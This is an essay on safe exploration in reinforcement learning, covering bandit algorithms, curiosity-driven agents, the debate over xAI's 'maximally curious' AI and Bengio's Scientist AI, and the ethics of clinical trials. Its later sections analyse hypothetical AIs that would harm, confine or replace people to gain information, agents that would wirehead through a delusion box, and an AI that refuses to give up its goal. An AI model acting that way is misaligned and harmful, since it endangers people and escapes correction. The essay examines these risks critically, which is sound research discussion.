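# Safe exploration: learning systems that seek informative data at potential cost to people

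## What exploration is and how it can harm people

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour. Statisticians and designers of medical trials studied related problems earlier. The problem exists because the system often learns most from actions whose results nobody can predict. A bad guess in a video game loses points, but on a road or in a hospital it can injure someone who may never benefit from what the system learned.

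### Agents, rewards and regret

In this literature, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, acts and learns from the result. It can be a robot, a program that places advertisements or a procedure that assigns patients to drugs, and it need not have a mind. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. After acting, it receives a reward, which is a number its designers chose to represent success. It learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward it can expect.

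Researchers often study the conflict between earning and learning in a simplified problem called the multi-armed bandit. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, who can find out what a lever pays only by pulling it. The gambler exploits by pulling the lever that has paid best so far, and explores by pulling one that looks worse in order to learn more about it. Each pull reveals the payout of only one lever, so the gambler can't do both at once. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient one drug never learns how another would have worked for that patient.

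Regret is the usual measure of how well an agent balances exploring with using what it already knows. It is the reward the agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If the best action succeeds in 80% of cases and the agent keeps taking one that succeeds in 60%, its expected regret grows by 0.2 with every choice. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) points out that computing regret requires knowing which action is best. Researchers can therefore generally measure it only in simulations, but theorists can still prove limits on it. For the better algorithms, expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of choices, so mistakes become steadily rarer.

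Regret gives equal weight to the reward lost by never trying a better action and the reward lost by trying a worse one, so an agent designed to keep regret low has to explore. Because regret is summed across people, lowering a hundred people's chances of recovery by one percentage point each produces the same regret as lowering one person's chance from 100% to zero.

### Three ways of choosing an action

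Russo and colleagues compare strategies using an example that can easily be restated in terms of drugs. One drug has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 uses, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of only five. A greedy agent, which always takes the action it estimates to be best, will keep prescribing the first drug and never learn whether the third is better.

In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, say one time in ten, and otherwise takes the action with the best record. It therefore keeps trying the second drug as often as the third, even though 1,000 patients have already shown the second to be inferior. If ε stays constant, the agent never stops doing this. According to Burtini and colleagues, epsilon-greedy appears to be the most widely used simple method.

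Optimistic strategies score each action by how good it might plausibly be. In UCB1, a standard version, the score is the average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of choices made so far and n is the number of times that action was chosen. The first drug then scores about 0.72 and the third about 2.14, so the agent picks the third. If that drug kept succeeding in 40% of cases, the agent would give it to about 140 more patients before its score fell below the first drug's. About 28 fewer of those patients would be treated successfully than if they had all received the first drug.

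In Thompson sampling, the agent holds a probability distribution over each drug's true success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution and chooses the drug with the highest draw. Its chance of choosing a drug therefore equals the probability, given the evidence, that the drug is the best one, which is about 82% for the first drug, practically zero for the second and 18% for the third.

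These rules use only the rewards so far and the remaining uncertainty. They treat two drugs with the same record of successes and failures identically, even if one drug's failures are headaches and the other's are deaths, unless the designers have included that difference in the reward. Even then, an action that nobody has tried has no record of harm. Optimism makes this worse by favoring uncertain actions. UCB1 takes every available action once, then gives the largest bonus to the action tried least often.

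Russo and colleagues treat caution as optional. The designer can restrict the agent to actions whose expected reward exceeds some floor. A floor of 0.5 would rule out the third drug until evidence from related drugs raised its estimated reward above that level. This protects patients from drugs with poor average results, but not from drugs that have good average results and a few terrible outcomes.

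### A trial on two patients

An agent may accept a loss for one person in order to learn something that helps others later. For example, an old treatment might succeed in 60% of cases, and a new one in either 80% or 40%. If the evidence so far gives the 80% rate a probability of 0.3 and the 40% rate a probability of 0.7, the new treatment's expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the old treatment is the better choice for any single patient.

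Suppose the agent tries the new treatment on one patient, and on a second only if the first trial succeeds. A success is twice as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad (0.8 against 0.4), so it doubles the odds that the treatment is good. One success raises the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, and a second raises them to 12:7. A failure is a third as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad (0.2 against 0.6), so it cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

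| Results so far | Probability of these results | Chance that the new treatment is the 80% one | Its expected success rate | Better choice for the next patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.300 | 0.520 | Old |
| One failure | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.450 | Old |
| One success | 0.520 | 0.462 | 0.585 | Old |
| A success, then a failure | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.489 | Old |
| Two successes | 0.304 | 0.632 | 0.653 | New |

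The first patient loses an expected 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 successes. The second receives the new treatment only if the treatment worked for the first, which happens with probability 0.52, and then loses an expected 0.600 − 0.585, or a little over 0.015. The second patient's expected loss is therefore about 0.008, and the two patients together lose an expected 0.088 successes.

Later patients benefit only if the trial changes which treatment they receive. The new treatment becomes the better choice only when the chance that it is the good one exceeds one half, and a single success raises that chance only to 0.462. A trial that stopped after one patient would therefore be a pure loss, since later patients would receive the old treatment whether the new one succeeded or failed. Changing their treatment takes two successes in a row. This happens with probability 0.304, and each later patient's chance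 of success then rises from 0.600 to 0.653, a gain of about 0.053. Averaged over all outcomes of the trial, the gain is 0.016 successes per later patient.

With five later patients, the expected gain is 0.080 successes, which is less than the trial's expected loss of 0.088. With six, the gain is 0.096, so the trial is worthwhile. With 10,000, the gain is 160, while the loss is still 0.088. This gain from using an observation in later decisions is called the value of information, and it grows in proportion to the number of people still to come. Some algorithms include the same multiplication explicitly. For example, POKER (Price of Knowledge and Estimated Reward), which Burtini and colleagues describe, adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward in proportion to the number of choices that remain.

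The figure of 160 is an average over very different outcomes. An agent that adopts the new treatment after two successes and never reviews the decision has a 19% chance of adopting the good version, which brings 2,000 extra successes, and an 11% chance of adopting the bad one, which loses 2,000. In the remaining 70% of cases, nothing changes for later patients.

Stopping at the first failure is a restraint that an agent maximizing only total successes would not follow. Knowing for certain which version of the treatment was being tested would add an expected 600 successes among 10,000 later patients, and a trial on two people captures only about a quarter of that gain. Even after one failure, there is a one-in-eight chance that the new treatment is the good one, and finding out for certain would still add an expected 250 successes, so the agent would continue testing. The possible harm to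 the two trial patients would do little to deter it. They could expect 1.2 successes between them on the old treatment, and losing all of that would still be less than one per cent of the trial's expected gain.

This arithmetic started in medicine, where Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for dividing effort between two treatments in clinical trials. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a first-person account by a statistician who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1971, calls bandits ideal models for such trials and reports that clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Researchers still seldom use bandits in trials. In *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) name the loss of statistical power as a major reason, because moving patients towards the treatment that seems better makes it harder to establish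 that it is better.

The number of later patients also matters in practice. Most patients with a rare disease may be in the trial, leaving few outside to benefit from it, and *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* concludes that the priority should then be to treat the people in the trial as well as possible. The two-patient example supports the same conclusion when fewer than six patients are waiting. It strongly supports the opposite conclusion when the future population is large, as it is for widely used software.

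### Safe at every stage of learning

Safe exploration requires every policy an agent uses while learning to be safe, not only the final one, as Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) state in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. A self-driving car that learned through several collisions would not meet this requirement, even if it became an excellent driver.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) expresses the safety condition as an inequality. The agent learns in episodes numbered n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, following a policy πₙ in each. A cost function measures harm separately from reward. The expected total cost of πₙ in the real environment, rather than in the agent's model of it, must not exceed a limit d in any episode. Many algorithms that work with such limits meet them only once learning has converged, and may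 exceed them before then.

Even under this version, a policy can keep its expected cost below the limit and still occasionally injure someone. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider this inadequate when a single violation can cause damage, so they require that, with high probability, the agent stay in safe states at every step.

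Whether the two-patient trial qualifies depends on what its designers count as harm and where they set the limit. If harm means a shortfall from standard care, the first patient's shortfall is 0.08 expected successes, so the trial qualifies at a limit of 0.1 per patient but fails at 0.05. The 10,000 people waiting don't change this, because under the definition benefits to later people cannot offset harm above the limit.

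An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot meet the condition, because it can find out which actions are dangerous only by taking them. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration almost impossible in that case. All three groups assume that the agent begins with some prior knowledge, such as a few states or a policy already known to be harmless. Where an accurate simulator exists, the agent can make its mistakes there and safe exploration is unnecessary, but Yang and colleagues think such simulators are rare in robotics and driving.

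*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to popularize the term "safe exploration". It listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents and called it arguably the most studied of them. Safe exploration differs from most of the others because a system with exactly the right objective can still do damage if it has not yet seen enough to know what its actions will do. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

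They observed that epsilon-greedy and optimistic methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, and suspected that more sophisticated methods could be worse, since consistently following a bad plan may do more harm than acting at random. This concern applies to simple methods too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant of epsilon-greedy in which the agent repeats a randomly chosen action for several steps in a row. This often helps learning, but in a car it would turn a twitch of the wheel into a sustained swerve.

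In 2016, the standard remedy was to hard-code ways to avoid known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter could have a fixed routine that made it climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this could work where designers could list everything that might go wrong, but not for an agent running a power grid. The problem they described is still open ten years later. Murali and colleagues write that typical reinforcement learning algorithms often disregard safety entirely.

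### Whose experiment, and whose injury

Much of what people call experimentation on the public comes from a company's decision to put an unfinished system among people and record what happens, rather than from an agent's choice of experiments. The system itself may not explore at all. For example, a test car can follow a fixed policy all day, always taking the action it rates best, while its operator gathers data for the next version.

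Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, explain that companies test self-driving cars on public streets because simulation cannot reproduce everything a car will meet. One Google test car, for example, came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. They argue that the companies are in effect experimenting on everyone the cars pass, whether or not those people know it, and that the companies gain most of the knowledge from tests whose risk falls on the public. The people inside the cars are also at risk. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis had injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. Linnet Taylor extends the complaint to software in general, arguing in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*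 (Issues in Science and Technology) that the habit of releasing products in "continual beta" turns their users into laboratory populations.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Limiting how an algorithm picks its actions does not stop a company from sending out a car that brakes badly, and a review board that approves a deployment does not see the many individual choices an exploring algorithm will make afterwards. Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that autonomous experimentation carries its own risks, which the controversies over ordinary platform experiments have not covered, and that these risks are urgent where large populations depend on the system, as in transport and healthcare.

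Vignola and colleagues remark that while an agent is unsure how its environment works, every interaction is in a sense exploratory, whatever the agent was trying to achieve. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) concerns AI agents that conduct whole studies with human participants. These agents also take over part of the operator's role, and the paper describes dividing responsibility between such systems and human researchers as complex.

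Much of the technical work also concerns harm to the machine. Amodei and colleagues warned that a bad action might destroy the agent or trap it in a state from which no later action leads back to good outcomes. Murali and colleagues tested their method on terrain data from Mars, with a rover as the machine to protect. The method found nearly three times as many safe states as the comparison method and never entered an unsafe one.

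These results apply only partly to harm to people. A rover that falls into a crater collects no further reward, so the loss reduces the total the agent is trying to maximise, and the owner who wanted the data pays for the wreck. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian can still complete its delivery. Unless someone has included harm to the pedestrian in the reward or set a limit on it, the collision doesn't reduce the robot's reward, and the robot may learn more from it than from anything else that day.

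The agent in the two-patient example is right, by its own calculation, to give a person a treatment that the evidence so far counts against, for the benefit of people that person will never meet. Doctors sometimes do the same, but they work under rules about consent and acceptable risk that do not come from such a calculation. Whether people should trust a machine to do this depends partly on the limits it works under and partly on why it seeks information. It may seek information only to improve later decisions, as in the example, or because its designers made gaining information a goal in itself.

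## Seeking information as a means and as an end

An agent that seeks information to improve later decisions and one that seeks it for its own sake often choose the same experiments. Their choices differ once an agent knows enough to act well but could still learn more, and that difference matters a great deal to the people it learns from.

### How much an observation teaches

Researchers measure learning by comparing an agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν) beforehand and w′(ν) afterwards. Its information gain is

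IG = Σ w′(ν) log₂ [w′(ν) / w(ν)],

added up over all the hypotheses. Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. It is zero if the beliefs have not changed. Its unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. An agent has to act before it sees the result, so it works with the expected information gain, in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, apply the same calculation to plans of many steps, because an agent can learn some things only through a long series of actions.

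In the two-patient trial, the new treatment succeeds in either 80% or 40% of cases, and the agent initially assigns these rates probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A success raises the probability of the 80% rate to 0.462, for an information gain of 0.462 log₂(0.462/0.3) + 0.538 log₂(0.538/0.7), or 0.083 bits. A failure lowers it to 0.125, for a gain of 0.124 bits. The expected gain from treating one patient is therefore 0.52 × 0.083 + 0.48 × 0.124, or about 0.103 bits.

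The agent learns more when the patient does badly. It also learns from a trial on a single patient, even though such a trial has no value as a means because it cannot change anyone's later treatment.

The agent learns nothing from giving the old treatment, since it already knows that the success rate is 60%. An agent whose only reward was information would therefore give every patient the new treatment. Suppose that, after many failures, it is 99% sure that the new treatment is the bad version. The next patient's chance of success is then about 40% instead of 60%, and the expected information gain is only about 0.005 bits. The agent still gives the new treatment because that gain is above zero. An agent that sought information as a means would stop once the expected loss from giving the new treatment exceeded the expected benefit to later patients.

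One reason to reward information itself is that agents that seek it only as a means can learn too little. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward it expects across every environment a computer program could describe. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, and in general it does not explore enough to perform optimally even in the long run. Cohen and colleagues designed an alternative called Inq, which usually pursues reward but sometimes sets off on an exploratory expedition. The more information it expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to go, up to a cap that keeps long expeditions rare. They proved that Inq's performance approaches the best possible in all those environments, provided there is a limit to how far ahead it plans. Inq's designers included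 the expeditions for the sake of reward, although during them it seeks information regardless of how useful that information will be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a very capable machine would need a drive to seek information for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it could study past cases in which seemingly useless facts turned out to matter, and set aside effort to find more of them. For instance, it might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up a discolored patch of ground only when digging took little effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely seek information by this kind of calculation, but do not claim to be certain.

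### Knowledge-seeking agents and the lure of noise

Some theorists have gone further than Inq and removed the outside reward altogether. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The first versions, from 2011, scored an observation by how improbable the agent had thought it. This works in a world without chance, where an observation can surprise the agent only because of its ignorance. In a world with chance, as Aslanides and colleagues explain, an observation can also be improbable because the world is noisy, and the score doesn't distinguish this noise from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The table shows noise and uncertainty separately for four things an agent might do.

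| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the old treatment | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Give the new treatment | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.103 |
| Toss a coin known to be fair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Read a random binary digit stored on a disk | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

An agent that sought surprise would toss the coin rather than test the treatment, and it would keep tossing forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by making information gain the goal. They showed that the resulting agent does not count noise as information and learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, but this does little to protect anyone else, because a trap would cut short the agent's own learning, whereas the death of one patient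 among thousands would not.

These agents are mathematical ideals that nobody could run in full, so practical systems use a cruder substitute called a curiosity reward. The system includes a model that predicts the next observation, and in the early designs that *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) traces, the reward was the size of the model's error. An agent with this reward can get stuck if it comes across a television showing random static. It can never predict the next picture, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds a version in which the agent holds the remote control and can turn on the static.

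*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the problem in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells are predictable, and the other half show a new random pattern of 200 binary pixels on every visit. However long a model trains, its typical error on the random half cannot fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore comes to prefer the random half as it learns to predict the other. The usual remedy is to reward the reduction in error, called learning progress, which soon approaches zero on pure noise.

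Information gain from static also goes to zero, but only once the learner has enough evidence that it is noise. Until then, the static might contain a pattern, so a Bayesian learner, which revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, has reason to keep watching.

### Musk's argument from interestingness

In 2023 Elon Musk founded xAI and proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favor humanity, because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could become the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and replied to these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

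To reach its conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. Developers can build an AI whose overriding goal is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without.
3. Its interest in people would last.
4. An AI that found people interesting would keep them alive, free and well.

In the remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk defends only the claim that people are more interesting than their absence.

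Alexander thinks no one can build a curious AI, at least with present methods. Developers reward an AI for curious-looking behavior, but many different goals would produce that behavior in training. An AI might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, which would leave no atoms to locate. Alexander adds that this problem is no worse for xAI than for its competitors. He argues that if training for goodness could produce its opposite, so could training for curiosity, and the resulting machine would prefer moon dust to cities.

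Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint and give an example in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows how far a system can stray from what its makers intended. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hold that how an AI talks early on has little bearing on what it will pursue later.

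Alexander would like to think that people are harder to predict than moon rocks, and so more interesting to a curious AI. But he points out that random noise is more complex than people on some definitions, so the AI might want to replace them with noise. His objection holds for an agent that seeks surprise or prediction error, but not for one that seeks information gain, because that agent learns nothing from noise it recognizes as noise.

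He also suspected, more broadly, that for most formal definitions of curiosity there may be something that satisfies the definition extremely well but that people would find very boring. The repair does not remove this concern. An agent that knows a disk holds random digits, and that they will not change, gains a full bit from each one it reads, about ten times what it expects to learn from the first patient on the new treatment. Yet nobody would call the digits more interesting than the patient. Musk seems to mean interesting to people, so a developer would have to build that preference into the machine, which brings back the difficulty Musk hoped to avoid.

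Alexander expects the interest to run out. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, he writes, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. The mathematics of information gain supports him up to a point. On average, an agent cannot gain more information than the entropy of its starting beliefs, which measures its initial uncertainty. For the new treatment, that entropy is 0.881 bits, and the first patient is expected to supply about 12% of it. Cohen and colleagues chose Inq's starting beliefs so that their entropy would be finite even with infinitely many possible environments, and proved that Inq's probability of exploring then falls to zero. It falls because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, as the same three researchers explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated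 the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), whose main theorem concerns the danger of exploring everything.

New generations would not remove the limit, because the agent's hypotheses already cover everyone who will ever live in its environment, and any true randomness in their behavior counts as noise. But the proof assumes that the agent's starting beliefs have finite entropy, which they may not. It also doesn't establish how long the agent would take to exhaust its curiosity about people. That could take a week, or longer than humanity would otherwise have survived. Alexander's suggestion that people would start to look dull after a thousand years is a guess.

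The agent could lose interest in people long before it had learned everything about them, because it could learn more from something else. Human curiosity shifts in a similar way. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookstore for another. Reading has made this person keener on reading, but the finished novel is of no further use. An agent that had lost interest in people would have no reason to hurt them for its own satisfaction, but it might want to use the Earth for its next investigation. Alexander imagines it taking the planet apart to build a particle accelerator.

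The premise that interest leads to good treatment seems the weakest of the four. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that keeping people happy, healthy and free is not a particularly efficient way to produce truths. The formula for information gain supports this, since it has no term for how the people under study fare. That is why the agent that was 99% sure its treatment was bad kept giving it. Once such an agent knew how people lived in comfort, it would learn more by making some of them uncomfortable.

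Musk's side can reply that an agent that still has much to learn from people has a reason to keep them in existence, because it would lose that information if they died out. Orseau and colleagues' agent has a similar reason to avoid traps. But this is a reason to preserve the population, not each person in it, and it weakens as the agent learns.

It also assumes that the agent needs real people. Alexander suggests that the AI might scan everyone, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, and study simulations that take fewer resources. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, seems at first to answer him. It gives four kinds of theoretical agent a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent write its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued, without a full proof in every case, that an agent seeking reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward,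 and that one seeking correct predictions would use it to make its observations easy to predict. In their argument, only the knowledge-seeking agent would mostly leave the box alone, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from observations it had made up.

Such an agent would not swap real people for imaginary ones. But Alexander's simulations start from scans of real people, and a machine with limited computing power can learn a lot by working out what the scans imply. Ring and Orseau's agents would not need simulations for this, because they have unlimited computing power. But if such an agent could learn everything about people from the scans, it would have nothing left to learn from the people themselves. Alexander's objection therefore does not depend on the agent retreating into fantasy, which the delusion-box result rules out.

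### From curiosity to truth-seeking

More recently, Musk has spoken of truth without mentioning how interesting people are. Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, quotes him as calling such adherence the only way to build safe AI. The investor research site Contrary Research gives xAI's mission as building a "maximally truth-seeking" AI and understanding the universe. A December blog post by Huffman (2026), *Speak of "Safety", but Mean "Control"*, reproduces a defense of Musk's view that AI should be maximally truth-seeking. The defense is mainly about chatbots that expose political lies.

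Seeking truth in that sense differs from curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* lists what the classic designs have in common: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model as the agent interacts, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. A chatbot trained to answer accurately needs neither that reward nor experiments on people. This makes truthfulness the safer aim for the people around the system, but Musk's 2023 argument does not carry over to it, since a truthful machine need not find people interesting or want them to survive. If "truth-seeking" means discovering as many truths as possible, the objections to maximal curiosity apply to it unchanged.

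### Curiosity as one value among several

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI and objects only to making it the whole plan for keeping one safe. Many practical systems already combine curiosity with other goals in a simple way, by adding a curiosity bonus to an ordinary reward.

Suppose the agent in the treatment example looks only one patient ahead and receives an information bonus that values one bit as much as one recovery. Giving the first patient the new treatment lowers expected recoveries by 0.08 and provides 0.103 bits, so the agent does it. If the treatment fails, trying it again would lower expected recoveries by 0.15 and provide 0.053 bits, so the agent stops. If it succeeds, the loss is about 0.015 recoveries and the gain is 0.123 bits, so the agent gives it to a second patient. The result is the same two-patient trial as before, but this agent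 values information for its own sake as well as recoveries.

The agent's restraint depends entirely on how many recoveries it treats one bit of information as worth. If it valued a bit at fifty recoveries, it would still give out the new treatment when it was 99% sure that the treatment was bad. Information theory doesn't determine the right value, and a value that suits one trial may be reckless in another where failure means death instead of a longer illness.

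Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether curiosity would remain in the mixture, because they think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. That seems plausible where curiosity serves other goals, but it fits badly with maximal curiosity, because they also argue that an AI will refuse to give up what it ultimately cares about. Their example is a machine that wants only titanium cubes and turns down the chance to want happiness instead.

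Alexander would postpone the question and first build AIs that follow orders. Musk could then order one to be maximally curious and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop. If curiosity were the AI's built-in goal, he could not correct it this way.

### A scientist that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating understanding from action. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with both accounting for uncertainty. Developers would train it to explain events and estimate their probabilities, without giving it any goal to pursue in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could still help to design experiments, because comparing what the theories predict can show which test would best tell them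 apart. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, so that people could block the action if the risk was too high.

Unlike the predictor, a knowledge-seeking agent is rewarded in training for making informative things happen. In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that the predictor should have no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They propose keeping the effects of its answers out of its training, so that an answer would not be rewarded for leading to a revealing experiment. Any part of the system that plans or acts would be separate code, open to inspection, and the predictor would check that part's actions.

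Critics doubt that the separation will hold. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter welcomed the direction but saw no real assurance of safety in it. In another exchange, the objection was that such a system no longer differs from a reward-seeking agent at high levels of ability. The reply was that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes, especially distant ones. This is a reason to expect less danger from a Scientist AI, but it is far from a guarantee of safety.

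The proposal has a more immediate attraction for the people a system might experiment on, even without superintelligence: a system that only recommends a trial leaves a person to decide whether to run it, and that person can refuse. But explaining existing data can't reveal the effect of a drug that nobody has taken. If giving it to a patient is the most informative next step, the Scientist AI can identify that step and estimate the danger, but learning the effect still requires someone to take the drug.

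## Who bears the cost of learning, and whether they agreed to it

Somebody has to be the first to take a new drug, and most of the benefit goes to later patients. The usual defense of exploring on people is that later patients gain more than the first ones lose. The two-patient trial easily meets this standard when 10,000 people are waiting.

That comparison does not settle whether the trial is permissible. The defense also holds only if a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another, and if the people who bear the loss have agreed to it or need not be asked. If researchers could have learned the same thing with less loss, some of the loss was unnecessary, however large the total gain.

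### Adding one person's gain to another's loss

Utilitarians accept adding up gains and losses across patients, because they value a recovery equally whoever recovers. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats many people as if they were one. A single person can sensibly accept pain now for a benefit later, but a patient who dies in a trial gets none of the later benefit.

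One reply is to ask what people would choose before they knew their place in the queue. If 10,002 patients arrive in random order, the trial raises each one's chance of recovery by about 0.016, so all of them have reason to accept it in advance, including the two who turn out to be first. This reply is good when chance decides who goes first and everyone in the queue stands to gain, but it doesn't justify harming a pedestrian who is hit by a test car and was never going to buy such a car.

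Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, define the value of a test as the information it is expected to yield, minus its expected ethical harm and cost. Ethical harm is a weighted sum that can include injury, unfairness and loss of privacy. They warn that this score, like regret, does not show how unevenly a test spreads its harm. A team could add a penalty for concentrated harm, but would have to choose its size.

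The benefits can be just as uneven. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 approved medical AI devices, 93 of which had not been evaluated at more than one site. Patients at a hospital very different from the test site may gain little from what the developers learned.

### Equipoise and informed consent

Doctors who run trials normally have to meet two conditions that do not depend on how many future patients there are. One is equipoise, which Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. A doctor in equipoise can assign treatment at random without sacrificing the patient's interests. But Ware (1989) points out in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the trial's own results can end this uncertainty. After a few more deaths in one group than in the other, the doctors start to prefer one treatment. Freedman's looser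 standard, clinical equipoise, lasts as long as the expert community disagrees, even if the doctors treating the patients have made up their minds.

An exploring agent fails the stricter standard almost by definition, because exploring means taking an action that looks worse now. In the two-patient trial, the agent assigns a 70% probability to the new treatment being worse. The agent could still meet the looser standard if medical experts disagreed about the treatment, but its probabilities don't show whether experts disagree, so a person would have to check.

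The other condition is informed consent, which means that a person freely agrees to take part after learning what the study involves, its risks, the alternatives, and their right to refuse or leave at any time. Consent answers Rawls's objection better than any total can, because a volunteer has chosen to take on the risk. But consent does not replace equipoise, and a review board can reject a trial even if it has plenty of volunteers.

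### Three trials of an artificial lung

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) drains a patient's blood, passes it through an artificial lung and pumps it back. By the early 1980s, a University of Michigan team and colleagues elsewhere had tried it on newborns who were close to death, and 28 of the 40 larger babies had survived. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) wrote that they felt compelled to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies.

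Their compromise was a rule called randomized play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. To assign a baby, the statisticians draw a ball and put it back. If the baby then survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, they add an ECMO ball. If the baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional care, they add a ball for conventional care. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which made the odds for the third baby three to one in favor of ECMO. That baby and the next seven received ECMO, and so did two more after the trial had reached its planned size. All eleven babies on ECMO survived, one of them with severe neurological damage from a brain hemorrhage.

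The rule did what its designers wanted for the babies in the trial, but the trial was much less informative for other doctors, because only one baby had received conventional care and, according to Ware, that baby was the sickest of the twelve. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that with a single control patient, the estimate for conventional care rests mostly on prior beliefs. Pawel and Held (2025) reanalyzed the results in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* and found a 99% probability that ECMO was better if one ruled out in advance that the treatments were equally good, and 86% if one initially gave equality a 50% chance.

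The urn design could easily produce this few control patients. If ECMO always worked and conventional care never did, every outcome would add an ECMO ball, and the urn would give conventional care to at most one of the first ten babies about 36% of the time. Starting with three balls of each kind would cut this to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues themselves wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

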